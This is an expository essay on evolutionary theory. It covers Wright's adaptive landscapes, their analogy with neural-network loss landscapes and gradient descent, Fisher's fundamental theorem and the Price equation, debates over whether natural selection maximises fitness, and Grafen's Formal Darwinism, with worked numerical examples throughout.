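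In 2013, Cristine Legare, Jonathan Lane and Margaret Evans tested how wording affects children's understanding of evolution. They gave 88 children aged 5 to 12 stories about how animals had changed over time. Some stories explained the change by what the animals wanted, some by what they needed in order to survive, and some by natural selection. Children who heard about wants were the least likely to interpret the change correctly. Surprisingly, stories about needs worked about as well as stories about natural selection, even though "they needed it" is the textbook example of a misconception. So wording can cause errors, at least in children, but not all purpose language has the same effect. The experiment did not compare different ways of describing selection itself, so we can't tell from it whether "selection favoured long tails" misleads anyone more than "long-tailed males left more offspring".

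## Wright's adaptive landscape and the loss landscapes of neural networks

Biologists often picture a population under selection as a hiker on a hillside, where height is fitness and selection moves the population uphill. The geneticist Sewall Wright made this picture, the adaptive landscape, famous in 1932. People who train neural networks use an upside-down version, in which height is the network's error and training moves the network downhill. Both pictures make it easy to imagine a traveller trying to get somewhere.

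### A map without labels

Wright drew his landscape for a genetics congress. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*, recounts that the organiser, E. M. East, feared biologists wouldn't follow Wright's mathematics without pictures. The drawing looks like a contour map, with plus signs on the peaks and minus signs in the valleys, but its axes have no labels. Wright thought a species had roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of genes, about 10⁸⁰⁰ of them peaks.

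The landscape has many peaks because a gene that helps in one combination can do harm in another, which geneticists call epistasis. Suppose organisms with genes a and b have a fitness of 1.0. Replacing a with A lowers this to 0.9, and so does replacing b with B, but organisms with both A and B have a fitness of 1.2. A population of ab organisms is then on a low peak, because either change alone lowers fitness. Wright wrote that selection would "easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but he wanted to know how a species could "continually find its way from lower to higher peaks".

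Wright's answer, which he later called the shifting balance process, relied on genetic drift as well as selection. It assumes that a species is divided into many small, partly separate groups. Drift carries some of them down into valleys, selection takes them up new peaks, and the groups on the highest peaks spread at the expense of the others. Biologists have argued ever since about how often this happens.

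Pigliucci asks why Wright thought that being stuck on a low peak was a problem. It is a problem only if the species ought to be heading for the highest one. Pigliucci prefers to see selection as removing whatever isn't good enough, so a species that survives has no need to move to a higher peak. This description is too weak, because selection will spread a type with a 10 per cent advantage even if its rival is surviving well. But Pigliucci is right that a map with a highest point makes every population below it look as if it has failed.

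### The slope for two types of bacteria

For organisms with one copy of each gene, a short formula makes the climb exact. If p is the share of type A, and w̄ is mean fitness, then in one generation

change in p = [p(1 − p) / w̄] × slope of w̄

The slope is the rate at which mean fitness rises as p increases. For the bacteria with fitnesses of 1.1 (A) and 1.0 (B), w̄ = 1 + 0.1p and the slope is 0.1 everywhere. When A makes up half the population, w̄ is 1.05 and the change in p is 0.25/1.05 × 0.1, or 0.0238. The original equation gives the same change, since it takes p from 0.5 to 0.55/1.05, or 0.5238.

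The factor p(1 − p) measures how mixed the population is. When A is at 1 per cent, its share grows by only about 0.001 in a generation, although the slope is no gentler. When A reaches 100 per cent, the population stops moving because there are no B left to replace, even though the slope is still 0.1.

The slope here is the difference between 1.1 and 1.0, so the formula is another way of writing that A leaves more offspring than B.

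### Two surfaces in one drawing

William Provine, Wright's biographer, argued in 1986 that Wright had merged two different surfaces. As Skipper and Dietrich (2012) explain in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, each point on one surface is a combination of genes, and its height is the fitness of organisms with that combination. Each point on the other surface is a whole population, the axes are gene frequencies, and the height is the population's mean fitness.

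For the two types of bacteria, the surface of genotypes has only two points, at 1.1 and 1.0, because no bacterium is half A. The surface of populations is a continuous line from 1.0 up to 1.1, and the formula applies only to this line. Provine thought that the smooth hills in Wright's drawing made no sense as a surface of genotypes. Discover's *Notes on Sewall Wright* quotes him calling one of the two versions "unintelligible".

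Wright replied in 1988 that Provine had mistaken a metaphor for a mathematical model. He said he had imagined genotypes packed side by side, each surrounded by those that differed from it by one gene. Pigliucci objects that genotypes can't be packed this way. If a species has 1,000 genes with two versions each, every genotype has 1,000 such neighbours, and a sheet of paper has room for only a few around any point. Wright knew he was simplifying, since he had calculated that an accurate version would need about 9,000 dimensions.

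Philosophers have since disagreed about whether the drawing is worth keeping. Michael Ruse defended it in 1996 as a heuristic, an aid to thinking that can be useful even if it is inaccurate, and pointed to biologists who had used it productively. Anya Plutynski took a similar view in 2008. Robert Skipper proposed a more specific use for it, comparing models of evolution. Wright had sketched how populations would move across the landscape under six sets of assumptions about factors such as population size and mutation, and only the shifting balance process carried them to higher peaks. Jonathan Kaplan replied in 2008 that computers can now run more precise models, so biologists no longer need the drawing. In 2006, he and Pigliucci had nearly recommended that biologists drop it.

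Skipper and Dietrich answer that nobody should expect a metaphor to be as precise as a model. They also point out that Wright's critics mostly drew new landscapes instead of abandoning the idea, which is good evidence that landscapes help biologists come up with ideas. But this doesn't fully answer Pigliucci's complaint, because a picture can inspire a lot of research on a problem that doesn't exist.

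Biologists can now measure the surface of genotypes. They treat it as a network in which each genotype has a fitness and links to the genotypes one mutation away. A network needs no axes, so Provine's objection doesn't apply to it. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, conclude that moving across a landscape is "no longer just a metaphor for evolution".

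### Thousands of directions

Ronald Fisher, another founder of population genetics, told Wright in 1931 that adding dimensions would leave fewer stable peaks, because a peak has to be higher than all its neighbours. If genotypes had random fitnesses, one with n neighbours would be a peak with probability 1/(n + 1), since each of the n + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest. That is one genotype in five with four neighbours, and one in 1,001 with 1,000 neighbours. But 1,000 genes with two versions each allow about 10³⁰¹ genotypes, so there would still be about 10²⁹⁸ peaks even though only a tiny fraction of genotypes would be peaks.

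In the 1990s Sergey Gavrilets argued that populations might not need to cross valleys. In his simplest model, each genotype is randomly either viable or not. If only 1 per cent are viable, then on a flat map where each point has four neighbours, the viable genotypes would be isolated. But if each genotype has 1,000 neighbours, a viable one has about ten viable neighbours, and nearly all the viable genotypes join into a single network of ridges. A population can then move a long way along this network through mutation and drift without losing fitness. The model unrealistically assumes that the fitnesses of similar genotypes are unrelated, but it shows that intuitions from hills can be badly wrong.

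A population, unlike a hiker, can also occupy many points on the landscape at once. In a large population of ab organisms, mutation keeps producing a few Ab ones. Most of their descendants die out, but one may acquire B as well and spread, without the population as a whole ever entering the valley.

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer 2026) describes a maze in which fitness is the same in every corridor, the walls are lethal, and the only exit leads to higher ground. There is no slope to follow, but the descendants of a very large population spread along every corridor until some of them reach the exit. Explaining their arrival doesn't require supposing that anything was looking for the exit. The ancestry of the first arrivals would look like a series of lucky turns, while the population as a whole would show a steady spread that was bound to get there.

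High dimensions can also make a climb extremely long. In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev described landscapes with a single peak that a population can't reach in any feasible time, even if it always takes the best available mutation. Srivastava and colleagues cite a case with 120 positions in the genome. No genotype is more than 120 changes from the peak, but a change that helps now may do harm later, so the uphill route can reverse the same changes again and again. Even if a new mutation took over the population every second, the climb would take longer than the roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds since the Big Bang.

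An earlier paper, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013), analyzes the NK model, in which each of N genes contributes to fitness in a way that depends on K others. Some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long, even when K is 2. If a standard assumption in computer science is correct, no evolutionary process could reach a local peak quickly on every NK landscape.

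This could explain why some populations keep improving. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* mentions that Kaznatcheev's theory is consistent with long-term evolution experiments, and the fitness of Lenski's bacteria has kept rising, but more and more slowly. But a shortage of useful mutations could produce a similar curve. Kaznatcheev's results are also about the worst cases. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) proves that if the links between genes that can reverse one another's effects form no loops, every uphill route reaches a peak in few steps. Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether the very hard landscapes occur in nature. If they do, a biologist can't assume that a trait is at even a local optimum just because selection has acted on it for a long time.

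### Nine letters of DNA

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured a real fitness landscape. They edited nine neighbouring DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Four possible letters at each position give 4⁹, or 262,144, variants. The researchers grew the variants together in a low dose of the drug for 14 hours and sequenced the DNA before and after to see which had become more common. This gave them a fitness value for 99.7 per cent of the variants.

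About 93 per cent of the variants made an enzyme that didn't work. The researchers removed those that had no working neighbour and analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 variants. It had 514 peaks, about as many as a completely random landscape would have, and 408 of them had lower fitness than the ordinary form of the gene. Wright expected populations to get stuck on landscapes of this kind.

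Papkou and colleagues then simulated a million populations, each starting from a random variant and changing by one mutation at a time until it reached a peak. Only 74 of the peaks were high, but 76.5 per cent of the populations ended on one of them, after an average of 5.6 mutations. Uphill paths led to a typical high peak from 93,597 variants, but to a typical low peak from only 28. In Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023), the ecologist James O'Dwyer notes that nobody could have taken this result for granted.

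One position in the enzyme seems to explain much of this. Nearly all working variants have one of two similar amino acids there, and most of the successful populations acquired one of these first and then improved. Which peak they reached depended largely on chance. On average, 1,000 populations started from the same variant reached about 30 different high peaks. So the simulated populations showed plasticity with respect to drug resistance, as Lenski's bacteria did with respect to fitness on maltose, but not with respect to any particular genotype.

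Papkou and colleagues point out that nine positions in one gene are a tiny part of a genome, and that other genes may behave differently. The landscape of the bacterial gene TetR has since turned out to be both rugged and easy to navigate. Srivastava and colleagues add that wide access to peaks is less special than it sounds, because even in a random landscape of long DNA sequences, an average peak has uphill paths from about 53 per cent of all genotypes. A path's existence doesn't mean populations will take it, so the simulated climbs are better evidence than the number of paths.

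### Loss landscapes

The loss landscape of a neural network has one dimension for each parameter, plus one for the loss, so a large language model's landscape has billions. Its builders choose the loss function, and a computer can calculate the height and slope at any setting of the parameters, including settings that training never reaches. Biologists have to infer fitness from how organisms survive and reproduce, and their estimates may hold only for the conditions they tested. For example, switching to a chemically modified version of trimethoprim would move the peaks in Papkou's landscape, because only some of the best variants also resist the modified drug.

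This contrast has exceptions. Training usually estimates the slope from a small sample of the data, so each step follows a slightly different surface. When a network learns a game by playing against copies of itself, the surface changes as the network improves, much as a host's landscape changes when its parasites evolve.

Researchers once worried that large networks would get trapped in poor local minima, which is Wright's problem with the landscape inverted. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that saddle points were a more common obstacle. At a saddle point the surface is level but curves up in some directions and down in others, so there is still a way down. With millions of directions, it would be surprising if the surface curved upwards in all of them. The same seems to be true of fitness landscapes. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* says that complex ones probably have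 many local maxima and many more saddle points. In 2018, two groups found that separately trained networks, which had seemed to be in different valleys, could often be joined by a curved path along which the loss stayed low. These paths resemble Gavrilets's ridges, but the researchers found them in real networks.

Much of the later work is about how step size affects where training goes. In the earlier example, with the loss (w − 3)², steps of one tenth of the slope took w smoothly from 0 towards 3, but steps of 1.1 times the slope make it jump to 6.6, then back to −1.32, landing further from 3 each time. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks often train close to the point where this would happen. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run, because the bouncing pushes the network away from the most sharply curved regions. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues,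 in work presented in 2025, compare the loss surface of language models to a river valley. Large steps bounce between the steep banks but still move downstream, and smaller steps at the end let the network settle near the water.

Something similar can happen in evolution. When mutation rates are high, a population may leave a tall, narrow peak for a lower, broader one, because most mutants on the narrow peak fall off it. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". Grimmer, Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) compared it with the flat minima of neural networks. In both cases, where the process ends up depends on the size of its steps as well as the height of the ground, so one can't predict its destination just by finding the highest or lowest point.

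### Lande's equation and gradient descent

In the 1970s Russell Lande extended the picture of a climb to traits such as length and weight, which vary continuously and depend on many genes. Lande's equation for the change in one generation is

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

Here z̄ lists the average values of the traits, and W̄ is mean fitness. The term ∇ln W̄ is the selection gradient, which gives the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness for each trait. G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and of the covariances between them. The update for gradient descent is

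Δθ = −η ∇L

where θ lists the network's parameters, L is the loss, and η is the step size. The minus sign is there because training goes down.

Both equations multiply a slope by something that determines the step. Engineers choose η, which in this basic version is a single number. G depends on the genetic variation in the population, and it can make the population evolve in a direction other than the steepest one. Suppose beak depth and beak length each have a genetic variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.5, and the selection gradient is 0.1 for depth and −0.02 for length. Average depth then increases by 1 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.09, and average length increases by 0.5 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.02, or 0.03. Beaks get longer even though selection on length itself favours shorter ones, because birds with deeper beaks also tend to have genes for longer beaks.

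Wright's formula has the same form. If we score each A bacterium 1 and each B bacterium 0, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). The slope of w̄, divided by w̄, is the slope of the logarithm of w̄.

Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, describe a more exact sense in which selection climbs. They measure the distance between two populations by how easy it would be to tell them apart statistically. By this measure, a rise in A's share from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent is a much bigger step than a rise from 50 to 51 per cent. With distance measured this way, selection always moves a population in the direction that raises mean fitness most steeply, which programmers call following the natural gradient. The derivation assumes an infinite population with no mutation or drift, and fitnesses that don't depend on time or on how common each type is.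 The version for average traits also assumes that the traits are normally distributed.

In 2025, Steven Frank proposed a more general law that covers natural selection, gradient descent and several other methods of learning. In each, the change is a force multiplied by a table like G, plus a bias and noise. Grimmer finds the law useful for classifying methods, but objects that we can't use it to determine whether a given training method could be an actual case of evolution.

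Grimmer therefore starts from a model of evolving organisms and derives the training methods from it. The organisms reproduce asexually, their genes take continuous values, mutation is equally likely in every direction, and fitness doesn't depend on how common a type is. In a lineage whose members differ only slightly, the average gene values move up the slope of log fitness, with the lineage's variance acting as the step size. Because the model follows only part of the population, it also needs a specific amount of random noise to represent drift. With this noise, ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses samples of the data, becomes a valid simulation of evolution. Adam, a popular training method that also carries over momentum from earlier steps, needs a small change first.

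Grimmer writes that selection "implicitly and automatically computes" fitness gradients. This is reasonable shorthand, but a training program calculates the gradient before it changes the parameters, whereas in a population the gradient only summarises which organisms left more offspring.

All of these derivations also require a fitness surface that stays fixed as the population's composition changes. In one of Lenski's flasks, the surface changes because the two types of bacteria each do better when rare. Mean fitness can even fall under this kind of selection.

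## Whether natural selection maximises anything

If natural selection is an optimiser, the usual candidate for what it maximises is mean fitness, much as training a neural network minimises a loss. Ecology textbooks often state that selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists, who study the mathematics of gene frequencies, doubt that the claim can be justified. Birch points out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that both groups have reason to worry. If the geneticists are right, ecologists have built whole research programmes on an assumption that may be false. But if selection doesn't maximise anything, it is harder to explain why it so regularly produces well-adapted organisms.

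### Fisher's theorem

The best-known argument that mean fitness rises is Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. According to the theorem, a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

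When generations don't overlap, the theorem is

change in w̄ due to selection = V_A / w̄

where w̄ is mean fitness and V_A is the "additive" part of the genetic variance. For equal numbers of bacteria with fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0, w̄ is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0025, so mean fitness should rise by 0.0024 in a generation. Wright's formula gives the same figure.

The word "additive" matters when organisms reproduce sexually. An asexual parent passes on its genome more or less intact, as Grimmer notes, so its offspring inherit the combination of genes that made it successful. A sexual parent passes on only half its genes, and a gene that worked well in one combination may work badly in the next. Fisher dealt with this by fitting a straight line through the fitnesses of organisms with zero, one and two copies of a gene. The slope of the line is the gene's average effect, and V_A is the part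 of the variance that these average effects account for.

For decades nobody else could derive the theorem in the form that Fisher seemed to give it, and geneticists kept finding cases in which mean fitness fell. Fisher knew about such cases and had published one himself in 1941. George Price worked out what Fisher meant. In *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, Price (1972) argued that the theorem is correct but concerns only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from selection. Fisher had usually left out the words that would have made this clear. The 1958 edition of his book was especially confusing because it apparently contained both an old version of the argument and its intended replacement. Few geneticists noticed Price's reading until Warren Ewens took it up in 1989.

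### What the theorem leaves out

Frank's later *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) gives the total change in mean fitness as

Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb

Here p lists the gene frequencies, p′ lists them a generation later, and b lists the genes' average effects on fitness. The term b·Δp is the change in mean fitness that would occur if gene frequencies changed while every gene kept its old average effect. Fisher's theorem is about this term alone. The other term, p′·Δb, comes from changes in the average effects. Fisher attributed these changes to the environment, in which he included the frequencies of genes in the population along with climate, crowding and other species.

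Price wrote that selection improves a species' fitness for "the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Those conditions have since changed, partly because of selection, and Price thought that mean fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise. This wouldn't have surprised Fisher, since a species whose mean fitness stayed well above replacement would eventually overrun the earth. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) draws attention to a neglected equation that Fisher published ten pages after the theorem. It sets the total change in mean fitness equal to the additive variance minus one amount for a deteriorating environment and another for crowding.

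Price had already found a more general equation, which splits the change in any trait in a similar way. If z is an organism's value for the trait and w is its number of offspring, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures the tendency of organisms with more of the trait to leave more offspring. The other term is the average difference between offspring and their parents, with each parent counted once for every offspring. Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 12 cm tall and leave three. If offspring grow as tall as their parents, the average height rises from 11 cm to 11.5 cm, all of it due to the covariance. If a drought also makes every offspring 0.7 cm shorter than its parent, the average falls to 10.8 cm, even though selection for height is as strong as before.

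When the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative, but the difference between parents and offspring can still outweigh it. The equation holds for every population because it follows from the definitions of its terms, so we can't learn from it which term will be larger. *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* describes a case in which only selection contributes to the change in mean fitness. If the relevant environment is non-living, a change in gene frequencies doesn't alter it, and the whole change in mean fitness is the variance in fitness divided by the mean.

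### One gene with constant fitnesses

The strongest case for saying that natural selection maximises mean fitness is a model with one gene, random mating, and a fixed chance of survival for each combination of the gene's variants. Mathematicians proved around 1960 that mean fitness never falls in such a model, and that the population can settle only at a maximum. But a population at a maximum can still contain some organisms with a very low chance of survival.

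Sickle-cell disease is the standard example. Suppose that where malaria is common, people with two ordinary copies of the gene have a fitness of 0.9, people with one ordinary and one sickle-cell copy have a fitness of 1.0, and people with two sickle-cell copies have a fitness of 0.2. If p is the share of ordinary copies and q is the share of sickle-cell copies, then

w̄ = 0.9p² + 2pq + 0.2q²

Mean fitness is highest, at about 0.91, when p is 8/9. Selection brings the population to this point and keeps it there, because the two variants then do equally well. An ordinary copy is in a person whose fitness averages 0.9 × 8/9 + 1.0 × 1/9, and a sickle-cell copy is in one whose fitness averages 1.0 × 8/9 + 0.2 × 1/9, both of which are about 0.91.

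At this maximum, 79 per cent of newborns have a fitness of 0.9, about 20 per cent have a fitness of 1.0, and about 1.2 per cent have the disease and a fitness of 0.2. Everyone would have a fitness of 1.0 if everyone had one copy of each variant, but some children of such parents inherit two copies of the same variant. The maximum is therefore the highest average fitness that random mating allows. The example also shows why Fisher needed the additive variance. People differ greatly in fitness, but neither variant has an advantage on average, so the additive variance is zero and selection no longer changes the gene frequencies.

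### How mean fitness can fall

Fitness often depends on what other organisms do, and then selection can make a whole population worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose microbes meet in random pairs, inherit their choice from their parent, and leave as many offspring as their payoff. When 99 per cent of them cooperate, a cooperator averages 2.97 offspring, a defector averages 4.96, and the population mean is about 2.99. Defectors do better at every frequency, so they become the majority within nine generations. Once they have replaced the cooperators, the mean is 1, the lowest possible in this game.

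Fisher's theorem holds throughout the decline in mean fitness. In the first generation, defectors increase from 1 per cent to 1.66 per cent of the population. If payoffs stayed the same, this would raise mean fitness by 0.013, as the theorem requires. But the increase also makes every microbe more likely to meet a defector, which lowers mean fitness by 0.020. The net change is a fall of 0.007.

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, thinks we should attribute only the rise in mean fitness to selection. Selection has no foresight, so Grafen measures it under the conditions in which it acts and leaves out what happens afterwards. Grafen also wants to leave out the effects of mating. In one simulation, mean fitness rises by 0.022 in the first generation if each organism fertilises itself, but by only 0.007 if the organisms mate at random. Gene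 frequencies change by the same amount in both cases, and Fisher's measure gives 0.011 for both. Grafen (2020) adds that Fisher's measure isn't quite complete, because selection can also raise mean fitness by removing organisms on both sides of an optimum.

Birch replies that selection changes the gene frequencies, so it is also a cause of any effect those changes have on fitness. This seems right. Someone who stands up at a concert gets a better view and gives the people behind a worse one, and both are results of standing up. Fisher's measure is useful for measuring how strongly selection is acting at a given moment. But if selection directly raises mean fitness by 0.013 and indirectly lowers it by 0.020, it isn't maximising mean fitness.

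Patrick Moran proved in 1964 that mean fitness can also fall when every combination of genes has a fixed fitness, in organisms with two interacting genes. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, reports that Moran also showed that mean fitness doesn't depend on gene frequencies alone, and that a population can come to rest somewhere other than a peak in mean fitness.

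A simpler case than Moran's, in which each organism has only one copy of each gene, shows how this can happen. Suppose half the population is ab and half is AB, with the fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2 from the example of a low peak, so that mean fitness is 1.1. The AB organisms leave more offspring, so A and B both become more common. But when an AB organism mates with an ab one and their genes mix freely, half the offspring on average are Ab or aB, which each have a fitness of 0.9. Mean fitness in the next generation therefore falls to 1.06. A population with equal numbers of all four types has the same gene frequencies as the original one, but its mean fitness is 1.0. The two populations would be at the same point on Wright's map of gene frequencies, and that point would need two different heights. Moran concluded that there was something wrong with the whole idea of such a map.

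Fisher's theorem also assumes that a parent's two copies of a gene have equal chances of reaching each offspring. Some genes bias these chances. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, for example, one type of X chromosome kills sperm that carry a Y. Suppose carriers of a gene have 20 per cent fewer offspring than other organisms, but a parent with one copy passes it to 90 per cent of them. For each offspring of an ordinary parent, the carrier has 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, offspring with the gene. The figure for an ordinary gene is 0.5, so the biased gene spreads by 44 per cent a generation while it is rare. Eventually every organism carries it, and mean fitness has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8. Selection among the organisms opposes the gene throughout, but the bias is stronger. The result could be worse in the fruit fly, because a population in which every X killed Y-carrying sperm would have no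 sons and would die out.

### Looking for another quantity

Even if mean fitness doesn't always rise, some other quantity might. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that moves in only one direction until a system comes to rest. According to Grafen, researchers in the 1950s and 1960s tried to use fitness as one.

No quantity of this kind can work for every population, because selection can take a population through a cycle. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take over the territories of blue ones, yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate with females, and blue males guard their mates against yellow ones. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that each colour had become common in turn over about six years. A quantity that depends only on the mix of colours can't keep rising through such a cycle, because it returns to its old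 value when the mix does.

For populations that do settle down, we can easily find a quantity that rises, but it may not be very interesting. Grafen simulates a game in which animals compete for a resource worth 2.5 offspring. Hawks fight for it, and doves share it with each other but retreat from hawks. Each animal has a baseline of 5 offspring, and losing a fight reduces its total by 5. When hawks start at 45 per cent of the population, their share rises towards 50 per cent, and when they start at 55 per cent, it falls towards 50 per cent. The population's closeness to an even mix therefore always rises, but we can define that quantity only if we already know where the population will end up.

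These hawks and doves partly fit the literal reading because, like McShea's and Flint's examples, they reach the same state from different starting points and would return to it after a disturbance. But this state isn't the one with the highest fitness. In the even mix, the animals average 5.6 offspring each before any limit on population size, whereas they would average 6.25 if they were all doves. A population of doves wouldn't last, because a single hawk among them would have 7.5 offspring. So if this population has a goal, it is an even mix of hawks and doves, not high fitness.

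Others have tried to defend the claim that selection maximises fitness by restricting it. Okasha suggested in 2008 that Fisher's theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment, with gene frequencies counted as part of the environment. Birch objects that when fitness depends on gene frequencies, selection can't act in a constant environment, because it changes those frequencies. Okasha's suggestion then amounts to what we already knew, that mean fitness rises when these complications are absent.

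Peter Hammerstein (1996) made a claim about the long run rather than about each generation. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The population with sickle-cell disease is at a temporary stop, because a mutation that protected people from malaria without causing the disease would spread. At the final stop, every organism does as well as it can given what the others are doing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Mean fitness can still be very low there, since a population made up entirely of defectors is also at a Nash equilibrium. A real population will reach its final stop only if the right mutations arise and the environment stays the same for long enough. Grafen has tried to prove a similar result, about organisms maximising their inclusive fitness, from more general assumptions.

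### How much maximising biologists need

Okasha's chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (2018) concludes that populations climb the landscape only under particular conditions, and even then don't usually take the steepest route. This is one of his reasons for distrusting the image of selection as a chooser, and he thinks Fisher's theorem supports only a weak sense of optimising. According to Wilson, Okasha holds that adaptationism, which treats selection as the main explanation of organisms, must rest on evidence and not on theory.

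Birch reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Selection could be said to maximise either a population's mean fitness or the fitness of each organism, and each claim can be about where evolution stops or which way it is moving. Birch finds that population genetics supports none of these four claims as a general principle, but doesn't conclude that they are all false, since any of them may hold for particular traits.

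These results favour the metaphorical reading of "selection maximises fitness". In general, types that leave more offspring still tend to become more common, but this principle doesn't involve a maximum. People who use the as-if reading can reply that they never needed a universal law. Gardner's *The purpose of adaptation* (2017) treats Fisher's theorem as the formal basis for saying that organisms appear to have the purpose of maximising their fitness, without claiming that they perfectly achieve it. Grafen adds that Price was wrong to hope for a fixed standard of fitness, because a new competitor or disease changes what counts as a good design, and a realistic standard has to change with it.

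The sex ratios of parasitic wasps show where the as-if reading still works. When two mothers share a host, theory predicts that 25 per cent of their offspring will be sons. If both mothers had only just enough sons to mate with all the daughters, each would have about a third more grandchildren. Selection doesn't produce this outcome, because a mother who then had extra sons would have even more grandchildren. A biologist can therefore predict the sex ratio correctly by treating each wasp as an agent, but not by treating selection as a designer trying to improve the whole population. Approximate maximisation is enough for such predictions, provided that the biologist knows which individual or group is supposed to be maximising what.

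Birch suggests that if selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, then finding a trait close to its optimum is some evidence that those conditions held when it evolved. Biologists could work out which patterns of mating, inheritance and mutation would have allowed selection to produce the trait, and then check whether the organism's ancestors had them. This check matters because a trait can also look optimal if the biologist has left out some of the alternatives or chosen the wrong measure of success.

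## Grafen's attempt to link gene frequencies to optimising organisms

In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, the biologist Alan Grafen (2008) argues that population geneticists who cite cases of falling mean fitness are refuting a claim that field biologists never made. Geneticists usually ask whether the mean fitness of a population keeps rising as gene frequencies change. When field biologists say that a bird maximises its fitness, they mean that it acts as if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible. Their claim is about what the bird can control, such as how many eggs it lays, rather than the gene frequencies of its population.

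Their assumption still needed a defence. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, proposed to start with equations for gene frequencies and derive from them a description of organisms that act as if they maximise something. The central proof of this Formal Darwinism project came out in 2002. In 2014 the journal *Biology and Philosophy* published Grafen's overview of the project, with commentaries by the geneticist Warren Ewens and others.

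### Five eggs

An optimisation programme is a precise statement of a choice problem, of the kind economists use. It consists of an actor, a set of strategies available to the actor, and a maximand, which is the quantity the best strategy maximises. One can write down a programme without claiming that anybody solves it.

Suppose a bird can lay between three and seven eggs. The more it lays, the less food each chick gets, so a chick's chance of surviving falls by ten percentage points with each extra egg, from 70 per cent in a clutch of three to 30 per cent in a clutch of seven. The expected number of surviving chicks is 2.1 for three eggs, 2.4 for four, 2.5 for five, 2.4 for six and 2.1 for seven. The actor is the bird, the strategies are the five clutch sizes, the maximand is the number of surviving chicks, and the solution is to lay five eggs.

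This problem doesn't mention genes or a population. Grafen (2002) connects it to both in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, starting from the Price equation, which here gives the change in a gene's frequency as the covariance between carrying the gene and leaving offspring. Grafen also assumes that an organism's success depends only on luck and on its own phenotype (its observable traits and behaviour). The genes can produce the phenotype in any way. Grafen then builds an optimisation programme in which the strategies are the possible phenotypes and the quantity to be maximised is the expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

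One imaginary actor can represent a whole population only if every organism faces the same problem. Lightning may kill one bird and spare its neighbour, but both must have had the same chance of being struck. If some birds always lived in rich woodland and others in poor woodland, a single programme could not describe them all.

Biologists had argued about what kind of average selection maximises when conditions vary. Grafen's answer was the average of relative success, meaning an individual's number of offspring divided by the population mean. Suppose half the birds lay large clutches and raise 5 chicks in a good year but an average of 0.5 in a bad one, while the other half lay small clutches and raise 3 and 1.5. If good and bad years are equally likely, large clutches yield more chicks on average, 2.75 against 2.25. But the whole population averages 4 chicks per bird in good years and only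 1 in bad years, so a chick raised in a bad year makes up four times as large a share of the next generation. The average relative success of large clutches is therefore (5/4 + 0.5/1)/2, or 0.875, and that of small ones is (3/4 + 1.5/1)/2, or 1.125, so on average selection favours small clutches.

The 2002 version also lets organisms respond to what they observe. A stag can't change the size of its skeleton after a rainy summer, but it may be able to change its feeding times. An optimal stag would use what it observes as well as a statistician could.

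### Four links

Grafen connects the two descriptions with two further terms, "scope for selection" and "potential for selection". There is scope for selection if the frequency of some possible gene would change, on average, in the next generation. Possible genes include those that no organism carries, so there is scope whenever organisms differ in expected success. There is potential for selection if some strategy in the set would have spread if any organism had followed it.

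For the birds in the first example, suppose that daughters lay as many eggs as their mothers did, and leave the fathers aside. Grafen's links are then as follows:

- If every organism is optimal, there is neither scope nor potential for selection. When all the birds lay five eggs, none does better than another, and no other clutch size would do better.
- If all organisms fall equally short of the optimum, there is potential but no scope. This is true if all the birds lay four eggs. It is also true if half lay four and half lay six, since both clutches yield 2.4 chicks. In either population, a mutant that laid five would have an advantage.
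- If organisms differ in how well they do, there is scope, and the expected change in every gene's frequency equals its covariance with the maximand. If half the birds lay four eggs and half lay five, the share laying five rises to 2.5/4.9, or 51 per cent, in the next generation.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism is optimal. The birds must all be laying five eggs.

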